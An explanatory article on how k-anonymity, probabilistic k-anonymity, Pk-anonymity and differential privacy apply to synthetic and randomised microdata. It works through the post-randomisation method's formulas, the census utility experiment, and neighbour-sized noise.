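# k-Anonymity for synthetic records: how noise provides it and what it costs in utility

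## What does k-anonymity mean for synthetic records?

k-anonymity is a property of a published table about people. A table has it when every row looks the same as at least k − 1 other rows in the columns that an outsider could use to recognise someone, so that anyone searching the table for a particular person finds a crowd of at least k. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced the idea in 1998, for tables of real records whose values a data holder had made less precise before release.

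Hospitals, banks and statistical offices can also publish synthetic records, which are artificial rows generated by a model fitted to real ones. These rows may still expose the people whose records were used to fit the model. One family of defences adds enough randomness to meet a stated privacy target, so that each released record could have come from at least k real people. The original definition of k-anonymity is hard to apply to synthetic records because it relies on counting matching rows in a finished table, and a synthetic table can hold any number of rows that don't describe a real person.

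### Microdata and linkage

*Microdata* is a table with one row, or record, per person. Researchers can use it for analyses that the data holder never thought of, which they can't do with a set of ready-made averages. Removing names and social security numbers does not make the records anonymous, because the remaining attributes, such as birth date, sex and postcode, often match only one person when combined. Attributes that identify people in combination are called *quasi-identifiers*, a term that Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, credits to the statistician Tore Dalenius.

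An intruder exploits quasi-identifiers by linkage, which means matching the records to a second file that lists the same attributes with names. Sweeney demonstrated this on the medical records of about 135,000 Massachusetts state employees and their families. The state's Group Insurance Commission had given the records to researchers and sold them to industry, believing they were anonymous. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Six people on it shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld; three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postal district. His birth date, sex and postcode were therefore enough to identify his medical record. From 1990 census summaries, Sweeney also estimated that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, probably had a unique combination of 5-digit postcode, sex and date of birth.

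Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, re-examined the Weld case and described the identification as only "purportedly achieved" through the voter list. One reason for caution is that a voter list omits unregistered people. If an unregistered man had shared Weld's birth date and postcode, the match would have been a guess. The case illustrates how linkage works, but it is weaker evidence of how often linkage succeeds.

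### The definition and its promise

Samarati, in *Protecting Respondents’ Identities in Microdata Release*, first stated the goal in terms of people: every combination of quasi-identifier values in a release must match at least k individuals who cannot be told apart. A data holder cannot check this directly, because that would require linking the release to every outside file an intruder might have. Samarati therefore substituted a test that uses only the table. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. Sweeney's definition is the same.

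The usual way to pass the test is *generalisation*, which replaces a value with a broader one, such as a birth date with a birth year or the postcode 94139 with 9413*. Five rows from an illustrative hospital file in Samarati's paper show this, with date of birth, sex and postcode as the quasi-identifiers.

| Private row | Released quasi-identifiers | Health problem |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1964, female, 94139 | 1964, female, 94139 | hypertension |
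| 30 September 1964, female, 94139 | 1964, female, 94139 | obesity |
| 18 April 1964, male, 94139 | 1964, male, 94139 | chest pain |
| 15 April 1964, male, 94139 | 1964, male, 94139 | obesity |
| 15 September 1961, female, 94142 | row withheld | row withheld |

Cutting dates down to years turns the first four rows into two matching pairs, so a released table of those four rows is 2-anonymous. The fifth row matches no other. The data holder could coarsen the columns until it did, but every other row would lose detail, so data holders commonly withhold such outliers instead.

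Suppose an intruder knows that a certain woman, born on 27 September 1964 and living in 94139, is in the file. Two rows match her, and the quasi-identifiers are the same in both, so the intruder picks the right one with probability 1/2. In a k-anonymous table this probability is at most 1/k, and later definitions are meant to preserve that bound.

The k-anonymity guarantee has two well-known gaps. First, it depends on the data holder having listed the right quasi-identifiers. If diagnosis isn't on the list, a friend who already knows someone's diagnosis can use it to narrow the group, and may then learn that person's income. Second, the rows in a group can all have the same sensitive value. In Sweeney's 2-anonymous example table, both black women born in 1965 have hypertension, so an intruder who matches someone to the pair learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. To address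 this second gap, l-diversity requires several different sensitive values in each group, and t-closeness requires each group's distribution of sensitive values to resemble that of the whole table.

### How synthetic records arise, and why they can leak

A *generative model* learns patterns from a table of real records and then draws new rows that resemble them. *Synthetic Tabular Data*, a survey by Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), describes one of the simplest, which is based on Naive Bayes. One column, such as diagnosis, is the target. The model counts how often each diagnosis occurs and how often each value in the other columns occurs with it. To make a synthetic row, the model draws a diagnosis according to its frequency, then draws an age, a sex and a postcode, each according to its frequency among patients with that diagnosis. The age may match one patient's and the postcode another's.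 Larger models, including Bayesian networks and neural networks, capture relations among many columns at once.

Invented rows can still harm real people. Suppose that only one patient in the file has a certain rare disease. In the simple generator just described, every frequency for that disease comes from this one patient, so every synthetic row with the disease reproduces the patient's age, sex and postcode exactly. More flexible models can do the same in less obvious ways. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that extensive research has found that generative models may memorise individual records and reproduce them.

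### Differential privacy

Cormode and colleagues call *differential privacy* (DP) the de facto standard for private data release, and it is the yardstick against which any k-based guarantee has to stand. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced it, define it as follows. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something. M satisfies ε-DP if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

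Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so at ε = 0.1, one person joining or leaving the dataset makes any output at most about 10% more likely.

An old survey technique illustrates the formula. Each respondent has a secret yes or no, reports it truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = ln 3, roughly 1.1, the truthful probability is 3/4. A reported "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose secret is yes as from someone whose secret is no, so a reader who began at even odds about a respondent can reach at most three to one. For a published count, the corresponding method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/ε suffices. Noise whose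 size is set this way, from a stated privacy target, is called *calibrated noise*.

The widely used looser version, (ε, δ)-DP, adds a small constant to the right-hand side, as Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy* writes out in full:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Many authors call this "approximate" DP, and the case δ = 0 "pure" DP, according to *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025). A procedure that publishes each person's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise leaves that person out, meets the looser inequality even with ε = 0. With 1,000 people and δ = 1/1,000, it exposes one person per run on average, so δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

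DP still lets people learn facts about a population. If a study finds that smoking goes with lung disease, a reader who knows that Alice smokes will think her more likely to be ill. Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a breach, because the reader would have drawn the same conclusion if Alice had not taken part. DP rules out any procedure without randomness, except one that ignores its input, so generalisation as in the table above cannot satisfy it for any ε. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that DP is a property of the mechanism that produces an output. k-anonymity is instead a property of the table. Anyone can check it by counting rows without knowing where they came from, which is its weakness for synthetic data.

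### Two tables that the row count misjudges

The first problem is that a release can satisfy k-anonymity without protecting anyone. If a publisher releases every real record k times, unchanged, each combination of quasi-identifiers occurs in at least k rows. The table is therefore k-anonymous, but every person in it is as exposed as in the original data. Ikarashi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2015) give this counterexample in *k-anonymous Microdata Release via Post Randomisation Method*, and Cormode and colleagues repeat it as a reason to set k-anonymity aside for synthetic data.

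The trick works because the test counts rows, while Samarati's requirement is about people. The two agree only if each person has at most one row, which Samarati and Sweeney both assumed. Ikarashi and colleagues repair the definition by requiring the released table to have as many rows as the private one. This condition is natural when the data holder alters real rows one by one, but it does much less for a generator. A faulty model fitted to 1,000 people could produce 1,000 rows by returning 100 of the real records ten times each. The table would have the required number of rows and be 10-anonymous, but it would expose 100 people's records. A less contrived example is the Naive Bayes generator, which copies its one patient with the rare disease every time it draws that disease.

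Conversely, a table can fail k-anonymity even when an intruder cannot link its rows to people. Suppose we replace all the quasi-identifiers in a table with values drawn uniformly at random. If there are a million possible combinations of values and 1,000 rows, about 999 of the rows will be unique, so the table fails even 2-anonymity. But the random values carry no information about anybody, so an intruder who knows only people's quasi-identifiers cannot link any row to a person. Ikarashi and colleagues conclude that such a table should count as fully anonymous.

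DP classifies both cases correctly. Copying involves no randomness, so changing one person's record changes the output with certainty, and the inequality fails for every ε. The uniform draw ignores the private quasi-identifiers, so the inequality holds for those columns with ε = 0. The two cases differ only in how the rows were generated, which nobody can determine from the finished table. A usable version of k-anonymity for random or invented records therefore has to take the mechanism into account.

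### Probabilistic k-anonymity

Jordi Soria-Comas and Josep Domingo-Ferrer's *probabilistic k-anonymity* keeps the 1/k limit on the probability of re-identification but doesn't require records to share the same quasi-identifier values. It appears in *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity* (Soria Comas, 2013), a doctoral thesis that Domingo-Ferrer supervised. The definition assumes an intruder who has the released table, knows the mechanism that produced it, and has an outside file of names and quasi-identifiers. A release satisfies probabilistic k-anonymity if, whatever the outside file, the intruder correctly links any person in it to that person's released record with probability at most 1/k.

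That probability depends on what a rational intruder would do. Soria Comas works through small cases in symbols, but they are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that Ann is 40, Bea is 45, and a mechanism that adds noise to ages releases one of their two records, showing an age of 41. The noise turns 40 into 41 with probability 0.3 and 45 into 41 with probability 0.1. With no other reason to favor either woman, the intruder calculates the probability that the record is Ann's as 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This is above 1/2, so the release does not reach k = 2.

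Suppose the data holder also released the other record, with an age of 46, and that the noise turns 45 into 46 with probability 0.3 and 40 into 46 with probability 0.1. If one row is Ann's, the other must be Bea's, so the intruder compares complete pairings. The pairing that gives Ann the first row and Bea the second has weight 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the reverse has weight 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that the first row is Ann's rises to 0.9, so the extra row has made the noise on the first one less effective. In a table of realistic size, the intruder has to consider every possible assignment of people to rows, which makes the bound hard to compute for an arbitrary mechanism.

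Soria Comas avoids the calculation by choosing a mechanism for which the answer is obvious. It divides the records into groups of k and randomly shuffles the quasi-identifiers among the rows in each group. In the hospital table, the exact birth dates of the two women born in September 1964 would be kept but assigned at random to the rows for hypertension and obesity. Every row would remain unique, so the table would not be 2-anonymous, yet an intruder would match the right diagnosis to the right woman only half the time. The shuffled data keep more detail than k-anonymous data, with the same 1/k chance of a correct match. However, the shuffle does not hide that both women are in the file, because their true quasi-identifiers still appear in it.

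### Pk-anonymity

Probabilistic k-anonymity limits only correct links, but Ikarashi and colleagues object that false links also do harm. Suppose an intruder wrongly believes that Ann is 70 and that nobody else in a file is over 30. The file contains one row with an age of 70, which belongs to Bob and lists a cancer diagnosis. If the mechanism rarely alters ages, the intruder will be nearly certain that Ann has cancer. Ann cannot easily correct this mistake, because she would have to disclose her real record, and the data holder cannot disclose it for her.

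Their own definition, *Pk-anonymity*, therefore limits the intruder's confidence, whether or not it is justified. The setting has three parts. There is a private table T, about which the intruder may hold any beliefs at all, expressed as a probability for each possible table. There is a randomised mechanism, whose workings and parameters the intruder knows. And there is a random one-to-one assignment Π of people to positions in the released table, which represents the shuffling of rows before publication. A mechanism together with a released table τ′ is Pk-anonymous if, for every set of prior beliefs, every person r and every released row r′,

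Pr[Π(r) = r′ | T′ = τ′] ≤ 1/k,

where T′ is the released table before anyone has seen it. In words, after reading the release no intruder can put a probability above 1/k on any row being any given person's, even an intruder who started out with the private table itself.

The extreme intruder, who is certain of the true private table, has no false beliefs about it, so their confidence in a link is the actual probability that the link is correct. Pk-anonymity caps every intruder's confidence at 1/k, so it also caps the probability of a correct link at 1/k. This hides each person in a crowd in the ordinary sense, because nobody can narrow the search for a person's row to fewer than k rows. Any k − 1 rows together hold at most (k − 1)/k of the probability, which leaves at least a 1/k chance that the person's row is elsewhere.

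Ikarashi and colleagues then prove that Pk-anonymity extends k-anonymity. A deterministic mechanism always turns a given private table into the same anonymised values. With such a mechanism, and under the equal-row condition, a released table is k-anonymous exactly when it is Pk-anonymous.

Every k-anonymous table is also Pk-anonymous, whether or not the mechanism is random. If a released row is identical to at least k − 1 others, the random shuffle could have put a person in any of them with equal probability, and no knowledge about the private table can make one more likely than another. The converse holds for deterministic mechanisms. Suppose that some combination of values occurs in only j rows, where j is less than k. An intruder who has the private table can run the mechanism, see what a person's record turned into, and narrow the search to those j rows, each with probability 1/j. Since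 1/j exceeds 1/k, the table is not Pk-anonymous. This step fails for a random mechanism, because even complete knowledge of someone's real record doesn't reveal what the mechanism turned it into. In the uniformly random table, for example, every assignment of the n rows to n people is equally likely, so the table is Pk-anonymous with k = n, although nearly all of its rows are unique.

The theorem lets data holders directly compare a k reached by coarsening values with a k reached by noise. Probabilistic k-anonymity has no such theorem, and Ikarashi and colleagues report that they could not find a version of it formal enough to compare fully with their own.

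### When no released row is anybody's

Both definitions assume that each released row, however distorted, is one person's record. This is true when a mechanism alters real records one at a time, but not for *fully synthetic* data, which is produced by fitting a model to the whole table and sampling new rows from it.

Probabilistic k-anonymity limits the chance of linking a person to the "corresponding record (if any)". A fully synthetic table has no corresponding records, so the definition, read as a statement about links, is satisfied for every k, even by a model that has memorised its input. Soria Comas's formula gives a different but no more useful result. Under the formula, the correct answer for a person without a released row is the empty set, so an intruder who always answers "no record" is always right, and the bound fails for every k above 1.

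Pk-anonymity can be adapted to synthetic records, but the result is no better. Suppose a "generator" only draws n rows at random, with replacement, from the n real ones, and each person is assigned at random to one of the drawn rows, as the definition requires. Because the draws don't depend on the assignment, every assignment remains equally likely whatever the intruder knows, and the probability that a given row belongs to a given person is 1/n. The release achieves k = n, the highest value possible, even though about 63% of the real records in a large table appear in it unchanged. The definition works for the mechanisms that Ikarashi and colleagues had in mind, which randomise each person's own row. Here it bounds the probability that a given row is assigned to Ann, which is unrelated to how the release could harm her.

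"Linking" therefore needs another meaning, and one of several candidates is provenance, or which real record a synthetic record came from. *A formalization of re-identification in terms of compatible probabilities* (2013) treats re-identification as a function that takes some released entries and the intruder's other knowledge, and returns for each real record the probability that the entries came from it. This suits generators that build each synthetic record from one real record, its *seed*. A guarantee can then require that at least k real records could have served as the seed with similar probability, a condition known as plausible deniability. If a model is fitted to all the real records at once, provenance is unclear because every real record contributed to every synthetic one.

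Resemblance is easier to compute, because distance-based record linkage works on synthetic files without any change. It pairs each record in one file with the most similar record in the other. The output is hard to interpret because the procedure always finds a nearest record. A synthetic record very close to a real one may be a memorised copy, or it may describe a type of person so common that any sensible model would produce it. A count of close matches measures one release and does not give a bound for the next release.

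Differential privacy (DP) doesn't require synthetic rows to correspond to real people, because it compares how likely the model's output is with and without one person's data. Its parameter bounds a ratio of probabilities, though, and doesn't by itself give the number of people a person is hidden among. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* also assesses the model rather than the rows. It reinterprets for generative models the three risks that European data protection law associates with anonymisation: singling out, linkability and inference.

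## How much random replacement hides a record among k?

Pk-anonymity caps an intruder's confidence in any link at 1/k. It suits mechanisms that alter each person's own row, and Ikarashi and colleagues worked out exactly how much alteration one such mechanism, the *post-randomisation method* (PRAM), needs to achieve it. PRAM is a simple case in which a data holder can pick k first and then calculate the noise, though it does not produce fully synthetic records.

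### Changing values at random

Statisticians at Statistics Netherlands proposed PRAM in 1997. *Post Randomisation for Statistical Disclosure Control* (Gouweleeuw, Kooiman and colleagues, 1998) describes the procedure. For each record, the data holder changes the values of one or more categorical attributes, independently of the other records, with probabilities fixed in advance. These probabilities form a table with a row for each true value and a column for each released value. If the entry in the "male" row and "female" column is 0.25, each man's record has a 25% chance of being released as "female".

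The yes-or-no survey technique described earlier is the same method with a two-by-two table, except that respondents do the randomising. *DP2-Pub* (2022) notes that the two are mathematically equivalent, so results on differential privacy (DP) for one also hold for the other. *An Information Theoretic approach to Post Randomization Methods under Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that the protection comes from doubt about matches, since even a row with exactly the right age, sex and income may be a mismatch.

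The data holder has a lot of freedom in choosing the probabilities and can set them so that the expected totals stay the same. In a file of 600 men and 400 women, changing each man's recorded sex with probability 20% and each woman's with probability 30% moves 120 records each way on average. Gouweleeuw and colleagues show how to find such probabilities, which let analysts use the altered file as if it were the original, at least for the totals that the data holder chose to preserve.

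Ikarashi and colleagues focus on a simpler form called *retention-replacement*. It keeps a value with probability ρ and otherwise draws one uniformly from all |V| possible values of the attribute. The draw can return the original value, so a value stays the same with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/|V| and becomes any given other value with probability (1 − ρ)/|V|. If the attribute is sex, with two possible values, and ρ = 1/2, these probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4.

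### The theorem and its worst case

Suppose the data holder applies retention-replacement to n records, treating each attribute separately but using the same ρ throughout. Ikarashi and colleagues prove that the release is then Pk-anonymous with

k = 1 + (n − 1) × ∏ ((1 − ρ)/(1 + (|V| − 1)ρ))²,

where the product runs over the attributes. The fraction is the probability of turning into a particular other value divided by the probability of staying the same. At ρ = 1 nothing changes and k is 1. At ρ = 0 every value is a uniform draw and k is n, which agrees with the earlier example of a completely random table. The bound is tight, so no larger k would be correct.

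A file of one woman and nine men shows where the formula comes from. Sex is the only attribute, and ρ is 1/2. The released file also shows one woman and nine men, and an intruder who knows the real file wants to find the woman's row. Either nobody's value changed, or the woman came out as a man and one of the men came out as a woman. For the two people involved, no change has probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and a double change has probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But any of the nine men could have taken her place, so the double changes also total 9/16, and the intruder can be only 50% sure that the row marked female is hers. The formula gives the same result, with k = 1 + 9 × (1/3)² = 2. The 1/3 is squared because a false match needs two changes, one that moves the woman away from her true value and one that moves somebody else onto it.

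Ikarashi and colleagues prove that the worst case is one in which one person differs from everyone else in every attribute, all the others are identical, the random draws happen to change nothing, and the intruder knows the whole private table. Since the bound covers that case, it needs no assumption about the data. The data holder can calculate ρ from k, n and the number of values of each attribute, without seeing any records. People could therefore randomise their own records before handing them over.

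In the paper's worked example, 100,000 records have three attributes: sex with two values, age with five bands and income with ten levels. The target is k = 100. Because k falls steadily as ρ rises, a simple search finds the required value, ρ ≈ 0.303. At that setting the three fractions are about 0.535, 0.315 and 0.187. Their product is 0.0315, its square is 0.00099, and multiplying by 99,999 gives about 99, as required. A person's sex then stays the same 65% of the time, the age band 44% and the income level 37%. All three stay the same for only about 11% of people.

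*Measuring identification risk* (2016) aims at a similar cap with another PRAM design. It chooses transition probabilities so that no intruder's confidence in a match can justifiably exceed a limit set by the agency. The method works for limits of roughly 0.35 and above, which corresponds to a k of at most just under 3. The theorem can reach k = 100 because it counts every other row in the file as a possible match, however unlikely.

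### One setting fixes both k and ε

The same mechanism also satisfies differential privacy. For retention-replacement, Ikarashi and colleagues give

ε = ∑ ln((1 + (|V| − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

where the sum again runs over the attributes. They state this result and the one for k separately, but the two combine easily. Each term of the sum is the logarithm of the theorem's fraction turned upside down, so the product of the fractions is e^(−ε), and the product of their squares is e^(−2ε). Therefore

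k = 1 + (n − 1)e^(−2ε), or equivalently ε = ½ ln((n − 1)/(k − 1)).

The formula does not depend on the number of attributes or the number of values. In the worked example, ε = ½ ln(99,999/99) ≈ 3.46, so one set of true values can be up to 32 times as likely as another to produce a given released row. By the same reasoning, ε-DP guarantees a k of at least 1 + (n − 1)e^(−2ε) for PRAM with any other table of probabilities.

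For retention-replacement on a file of known size, Pk-anonymity and ε-DP determine each other, although *Pk-Anonymization Meets Differential Privacy* (2024) describes them as independent measures and studies how they relate. Ikarashi and colleagues offer an algorithm for data holders who want both guarantees. It computes one ρ from k and another from ε and uses the smaller, in effect picking the stricter of two values of ε.

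### What a k that grows with n promises

Because of the factor n − 1, doubling the number of records while keeping ρ fixed roughly doubles k, although no record is any noisier than before. If the data holder keeps k fixed instead, the noise on each record can shrink as the file grows. For k = 2 on 2,458,285 records, the formula allows ε = ½ ln(2,458,284) ≈ 7.36. At that level a released row can be about 1,570 times as likely to come from one person's true values as from another's.

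This is a weak guarantee by the usual standards of DP. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that DP's promise becomes meaningless when ε is large, and that the data holder then has to measure the disclosure risk of the release. Pk-anonymity still limits the probability of any link to 1/2. In the worst case behind the theorem, the intruder puts probability 1/2 on the correct row and spreads the other half over 2,458,284 rows, at about one in five million each, so the record is not hidden between two equally plausible rows as it would be in an ordinary 2-anonymous table.

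The theorem also assumes that only the randomised values give the intruder any clue to which row is whose. Suppose the data holder leaves the town column unrandomised, and 1,000 of the rows come from a person's town. The intruder can ignore all the other rows, so n is 1,000 and k = 1 + 999/2,458,284, or about 1.0004, which is almost no protection. The mechanism's ε for the randomised columns stays at 7.36, because it doesn't depend on n.

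However, the worst case is extremely unlikely in a large file. Take four attributes with 2, 18, 12 and 3 values, for which k = 2 on the full 2,458,285 records means ρ ≈ 0.45. Suppose again that one person differs from everybody else in every attribute. Each of the other records has only a 0.007% chance of coming out with exactly that person's values, but about 172 of them do. The person's own record comes out unchanged only 11% of the time. An intruder who knows the private table would therefore typically give each of the 172 or so matching rows a probability of about 1 in 1,600 of being the right one, far below the 1/2 that k = 2 allows. This calculation describes a typical outcome for one kind of table, so a data holder who wants to rely on it would have to show that the actual release is typical.

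### Recovering counts from randomised records

Counting randomised records directly gives wrong answers, because the uniform draws make the levels of each attribute look more equally common than they are. An analyst can correct for this because the probabilities are public. Suppose that 4,000 of the 100,000 people in the worked example are at the top income level. With ρ = 0.303, each record has a 6.97% chance of receiving that level through a uniform draw, which contributes 6,970 rows on average. Retained true values add another 1,212. The analyst therefore sees about 8,182 rows, subtracts 6,970 and divides by 0.303, which gives back 4,000.

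The correction is right on average, but it magnifies random variation. The number of rows at the top level varies by about 85 between runs, and dividing by 0.303 turns this into an error of about 280 people, or 7% of the true count. With 1,000 people and the same ρ, the true count would be 40 and the typical error 28. Estimates of small counts can be negative. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Randomized Response*, set negative estimates to zero and rescale the rest.

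For combinations of attributes, the analyst inverts the whole table of transition probabilities. Ruiz (2026), in *λ-randomization*, gives an exact formula for this inverse under retention-replacement, which avoids inverting a huge matrix numerically. But Ruiz explicitly leaves aside sampling error, which is the larger problem here. The inverse divides by ρ once for each attribute in the combination, so at ρ = 0.303 it can magnify chance deviations in a three-way table by a factor of up to about 36.

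### The census experiment

Ikarashi and colleagues tested how much accuracy remains after randomisation, using seven attributes of 2,458,285 records from a US census dataset: sex (2 values), age (18), income (12), whether the person worked last year (3), whether the person worked last week (3), education (18) and travel time to work (20). They randomised the records, reconstructed the cross-tabulation, which is the count of people for every combination of values, and compared it with the real one. They measured error as the sum of the absolute differences over all combinations, divided by the number of records.

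The experiment varied the number of records, the number of attributes and k. With k = 2 and the first four attributes, the error was high for 245 records and almost zero for the full file. With the full file, the error rose with the number of attributes when k was 2, and with k when there were four attributes. The paper describes both increases as quite small, and it plots the errors without giving their values.

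Most of this follows from the formulas. The table below gives the ρ and ε calculated from them for the worked example and three of the census settings.

| Setting | k | ε | ρ | Records left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 records, 3 attributes | 100 | 3.46 | 0.30 | 11% |
| 245 census records, 4 attributes | 2 | 2.75 | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| 2,458,285 census records, 4 attributes | 2 | 7.36 | 0.45 | 11% |
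| 2,458,285 census records, 7 attributes | 2 | 7.36 | 0.17 | 0.03% |

More records average out the chance errors and let the data holder use a higher ρ for the same k. However, the higher ρ also raises the privacy loss ε from 2.75 to 7.36. The near-zero error on the full file therefore reflects weak noise on a very large file, and a hospital with a few thousand patients can't learn much from it about its own data.

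Raising k has a mild effect because ε depends on half the logarithm of k − 1. Going from k = 2 to k = 100 on the full file lowers ε from 7.36 to 5.06 and ρ from 0.45 to about 0.27.

The result for seven attributes is harder to accept. Seven attributes have 1,399,680 possible combinations, so the average cell of the full cross-tabulation holds fewer than two people. At ρ = 0.17, plain inversion would typically misestimate a single cell by on the order of 100,000 people. The plotted errors must come from another kind of estimate, probably an iterative one that rules out impossible counts, or from smaller tables. In either case, they are poor evidence that an analyst could recover a seven-way table cell by cell.

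### Why many attributes do so much damage

Each attribute adds its own term to ε, and the total is fixed for a given k, so adding attributes leaves less ε for each. Going from four attributes to seven in the census file lowers ρ from 0.45 to 0.17. Each added attribute also gives a record another chance to change. With seven, only about 700 of the 2.46 million people in the file would keep all their true values. The other records would mix true and random values, including combinations that hardly exist in reality, such as small children with long commutes.

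Random replacement damages relations between attributes more than single attributes. Covariance measures how two attributes vary together, and Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas prove that retention-replacement multiplies it by the product of the attributes' retention probabilities. Ruiz derives the same kind of loss. If both probabilities are ρ = 0.45, about 20% of the covariance remains, and at ρ = 0.17 only 3% does. If all attributes share the same ρ, the strongest relation remains the strongest, but an analyst needs far more records to detect it.

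One remedy is to treat the whole record as a single attribute and either keep it or replace it entirely. This works well for four census attributes, which have 1,296 combinations. At the same k = 2 and ε = 7.36, the mechanism could leave 55% of the records unchanged instead of 11%. For seven attributes it could leave only 0.1% unchanged, because a uniform draw can land on so many combinations. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas show that there must be many more records than combinations. If the two numbers are equal, the relative error exceeds 200% even when people are spread evenly over the combinations.

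The Adult dataset, a standard test file with about 32,500 records, runs into this limit. Its eight categorical attributes allow 1,814,400 combinations, which ruled out joint randomisation of whole records. A compromise is to group related attributes and randomise each group jointly. In a test on counts defined by two attributes, this gave a median relative error of about 7% with a retention parameter of 0.7. Depending on how the groups were formed, the error was between 20% and 45% with a parameter of 0.3, and between 29% and 51% with 0.1. At these two lower settings, randomising every attribute separately did better than grouping.

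The theorem gives the k that these settings would provide, although they were not chosen to reach a particular k. If a data holder applied retention-replacement to all eight attributes of that file, ρ = 0.7 would give an ε of about 22 and a k indistinguishable from 1. Even ρ = 0.3 would give k ≈ 1.00002. Only ρ = 0.1 would hide anyone to a meaningful degree, with k ≈ 4. On a file of ordinary size with eight attributes, the settings that keep counts accurate therefore leave k at about 1.

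Sampling from a fitted model avoids much of this damage because, as Cormode and colleagues explain, DP methods for synthetic data mostly add noise to the numbers computed from the records rather than to the records themselves. Noise can also be added while training a neural generator. In the worked example, the data holder could count the people in each of the 100 combinations of sex, age band and income level, and add Laplace noise to every count. Changing one person's record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so noise of scale 2/ε is enough. At the same ε of 3.46, the typical error in the number of people at the top income level would be between two and three, compared with 280 under PRAM. Drawing 100,000 synthetic rows from the noisy counts would add a sampling error of about 60.

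PRAM loses more utility because it protects each record separately, before anyone adds the records up. But if people randomise their own answers, nobody needs to trust the data holder. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas point out that an analyst can also create synthetic data by estimating the joint distribution from the randomised records and repeating each combination according to its estimated frequency. This step uses only randomised data, so the same ε applies to the new table. The 1/k limit on links no longer has any meaning, as with any fully synthetic table.

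## How is noise sized to a record's neighbours?

Post-randomisation applies the same probabilities to every record, so a setting strong enough to hide the most unusual person in a file also scrambles the records of people who already look like hundreds of others. When the attributes are numeric, a data holder can instead size the noise to each record. Each record is treated as a point in space, with one axis per attribute and the axes scaled to make distances comparable. A small shift is enough to make an intruder confuse one person with another in a crowded region, but someone far from everybody else needs a larger one.

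### Isolation and the t-radius

Chawla, Dwork and colleagues built a theory on this idea in *Toward Privacy in Public Databases* (2005). Three of them, Dwork, McSherry and Adam Smith, helped introduce differential privacy (DP) a year later. The 2005 paper starts from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison's phrase "protection from being brought to the attention of others", which they took to mean blending in with a crowd.

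Their intruder reads the release and guesses somebody's whole record, as a point q. Let δ be the distance from q to a real record y. The guess *isolates* y if fewer than t real records lie within distance cδ of q. The parameter t is the size of the crowd that should surround a person, and c sets how much better the guess must fit one person than the crowd. Suppose t = 10, c = 4, and a guess lands at distance 1 from Ann's record. If only six real records, including Ann's, lie within distance 4 of the guess, it isolates her. If thirty do, it doesn't isolate her, because it resembles many other people nearly as well.

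The noise depends on a record's *t-radius*, the smallest distance within which t real records lie, counting the record itself. The data holder can move the record to a random point inside the ball of that radius around it, move it to a random point on the ball's surface, or add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise whose typical total length equals the radius. With t = 10, each record moves by about the distance to its ninth-nearest neighbour, so more isolated records move further.

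Chawla and colleagues proved, without any assumption about the data, that groups of similar people remain recognisable under this noise. In a group of at least t records, no two of them more than D apart, every member's t-radius is at most D. The ball and surface versions therefore move each member by at most D, and any two members end up at most 3D apart. An analyst who finds the tightest clusters in the noisy data thus gets clusters at most three times as wide as the best ones in the real data. If the records come from several Gaussian clusters with centres far enough apart, the analyst can also work out which records came from the same cluster.

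Chawla and colleagues did not favour sampling artificial records from a fitted model, because a model discards local facts. A town planning a bus route needs to know where its elderly residents actually live, even if the pattern is a statistical accident that a good model would smooth away.

### What the proofs cover

Privacy was much harder to prove. Ideally, the release would not noticeably improve any intruder's chance of isolating someone, whatever the intruder already knows. Chawla and colleagues had in mind a difference of about 1 in 1,000. They report that no useful release can meet this standard for all data and all background knowledge, so they looked for special cases in which it holds.

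For noise on the ball's surface they found two such cases, both with t = 2, c = 4 and records drawn from a sphere. In one, the file contains only two records. In the other, the intruder already knows the exact values of every record except one, and tries to isolate that one from its noisy version. The chance of success shrinks exponentially as the number of attributes grows, but there is no such protection with few attributes. Against the ball version, an intruder with no background knowledge can always achieve a success probability of the order of e^(−m)/log(n/t), where m is the number of attributes and n the number of records.

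In the realistic case, unlike the previous two, every record in a large file carries noise sized to its neighbours. The size of each shift then contains information about other people, although the intruder sees fewer exact values. Suppose income is the only attribute, t is 2, and the data holder uses the surface version. Ann earns 40,000 and her nearest neighbour earns 43,000, so the release shows Ann's income as either 37,000 or 43,000. If Ann can recognise her row, she learns that somebody earns one of those two amounts. With a hundred attributes, the neighbour could lie in any direction, so the distance alone reveals much less.

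The example also shows why this noise cannot satisfy DP. If the neighbour leaves the file and the next-nearest person earns 60,000, Ann's income comes out as 20,000 or 60,000. Removing one person has made the earlier outputs impossible, so the DP inequality fails for every ε. The retention probability that Ikarashi and colleagues use does not leak information this way, because the data holder computes it without looking at the records.

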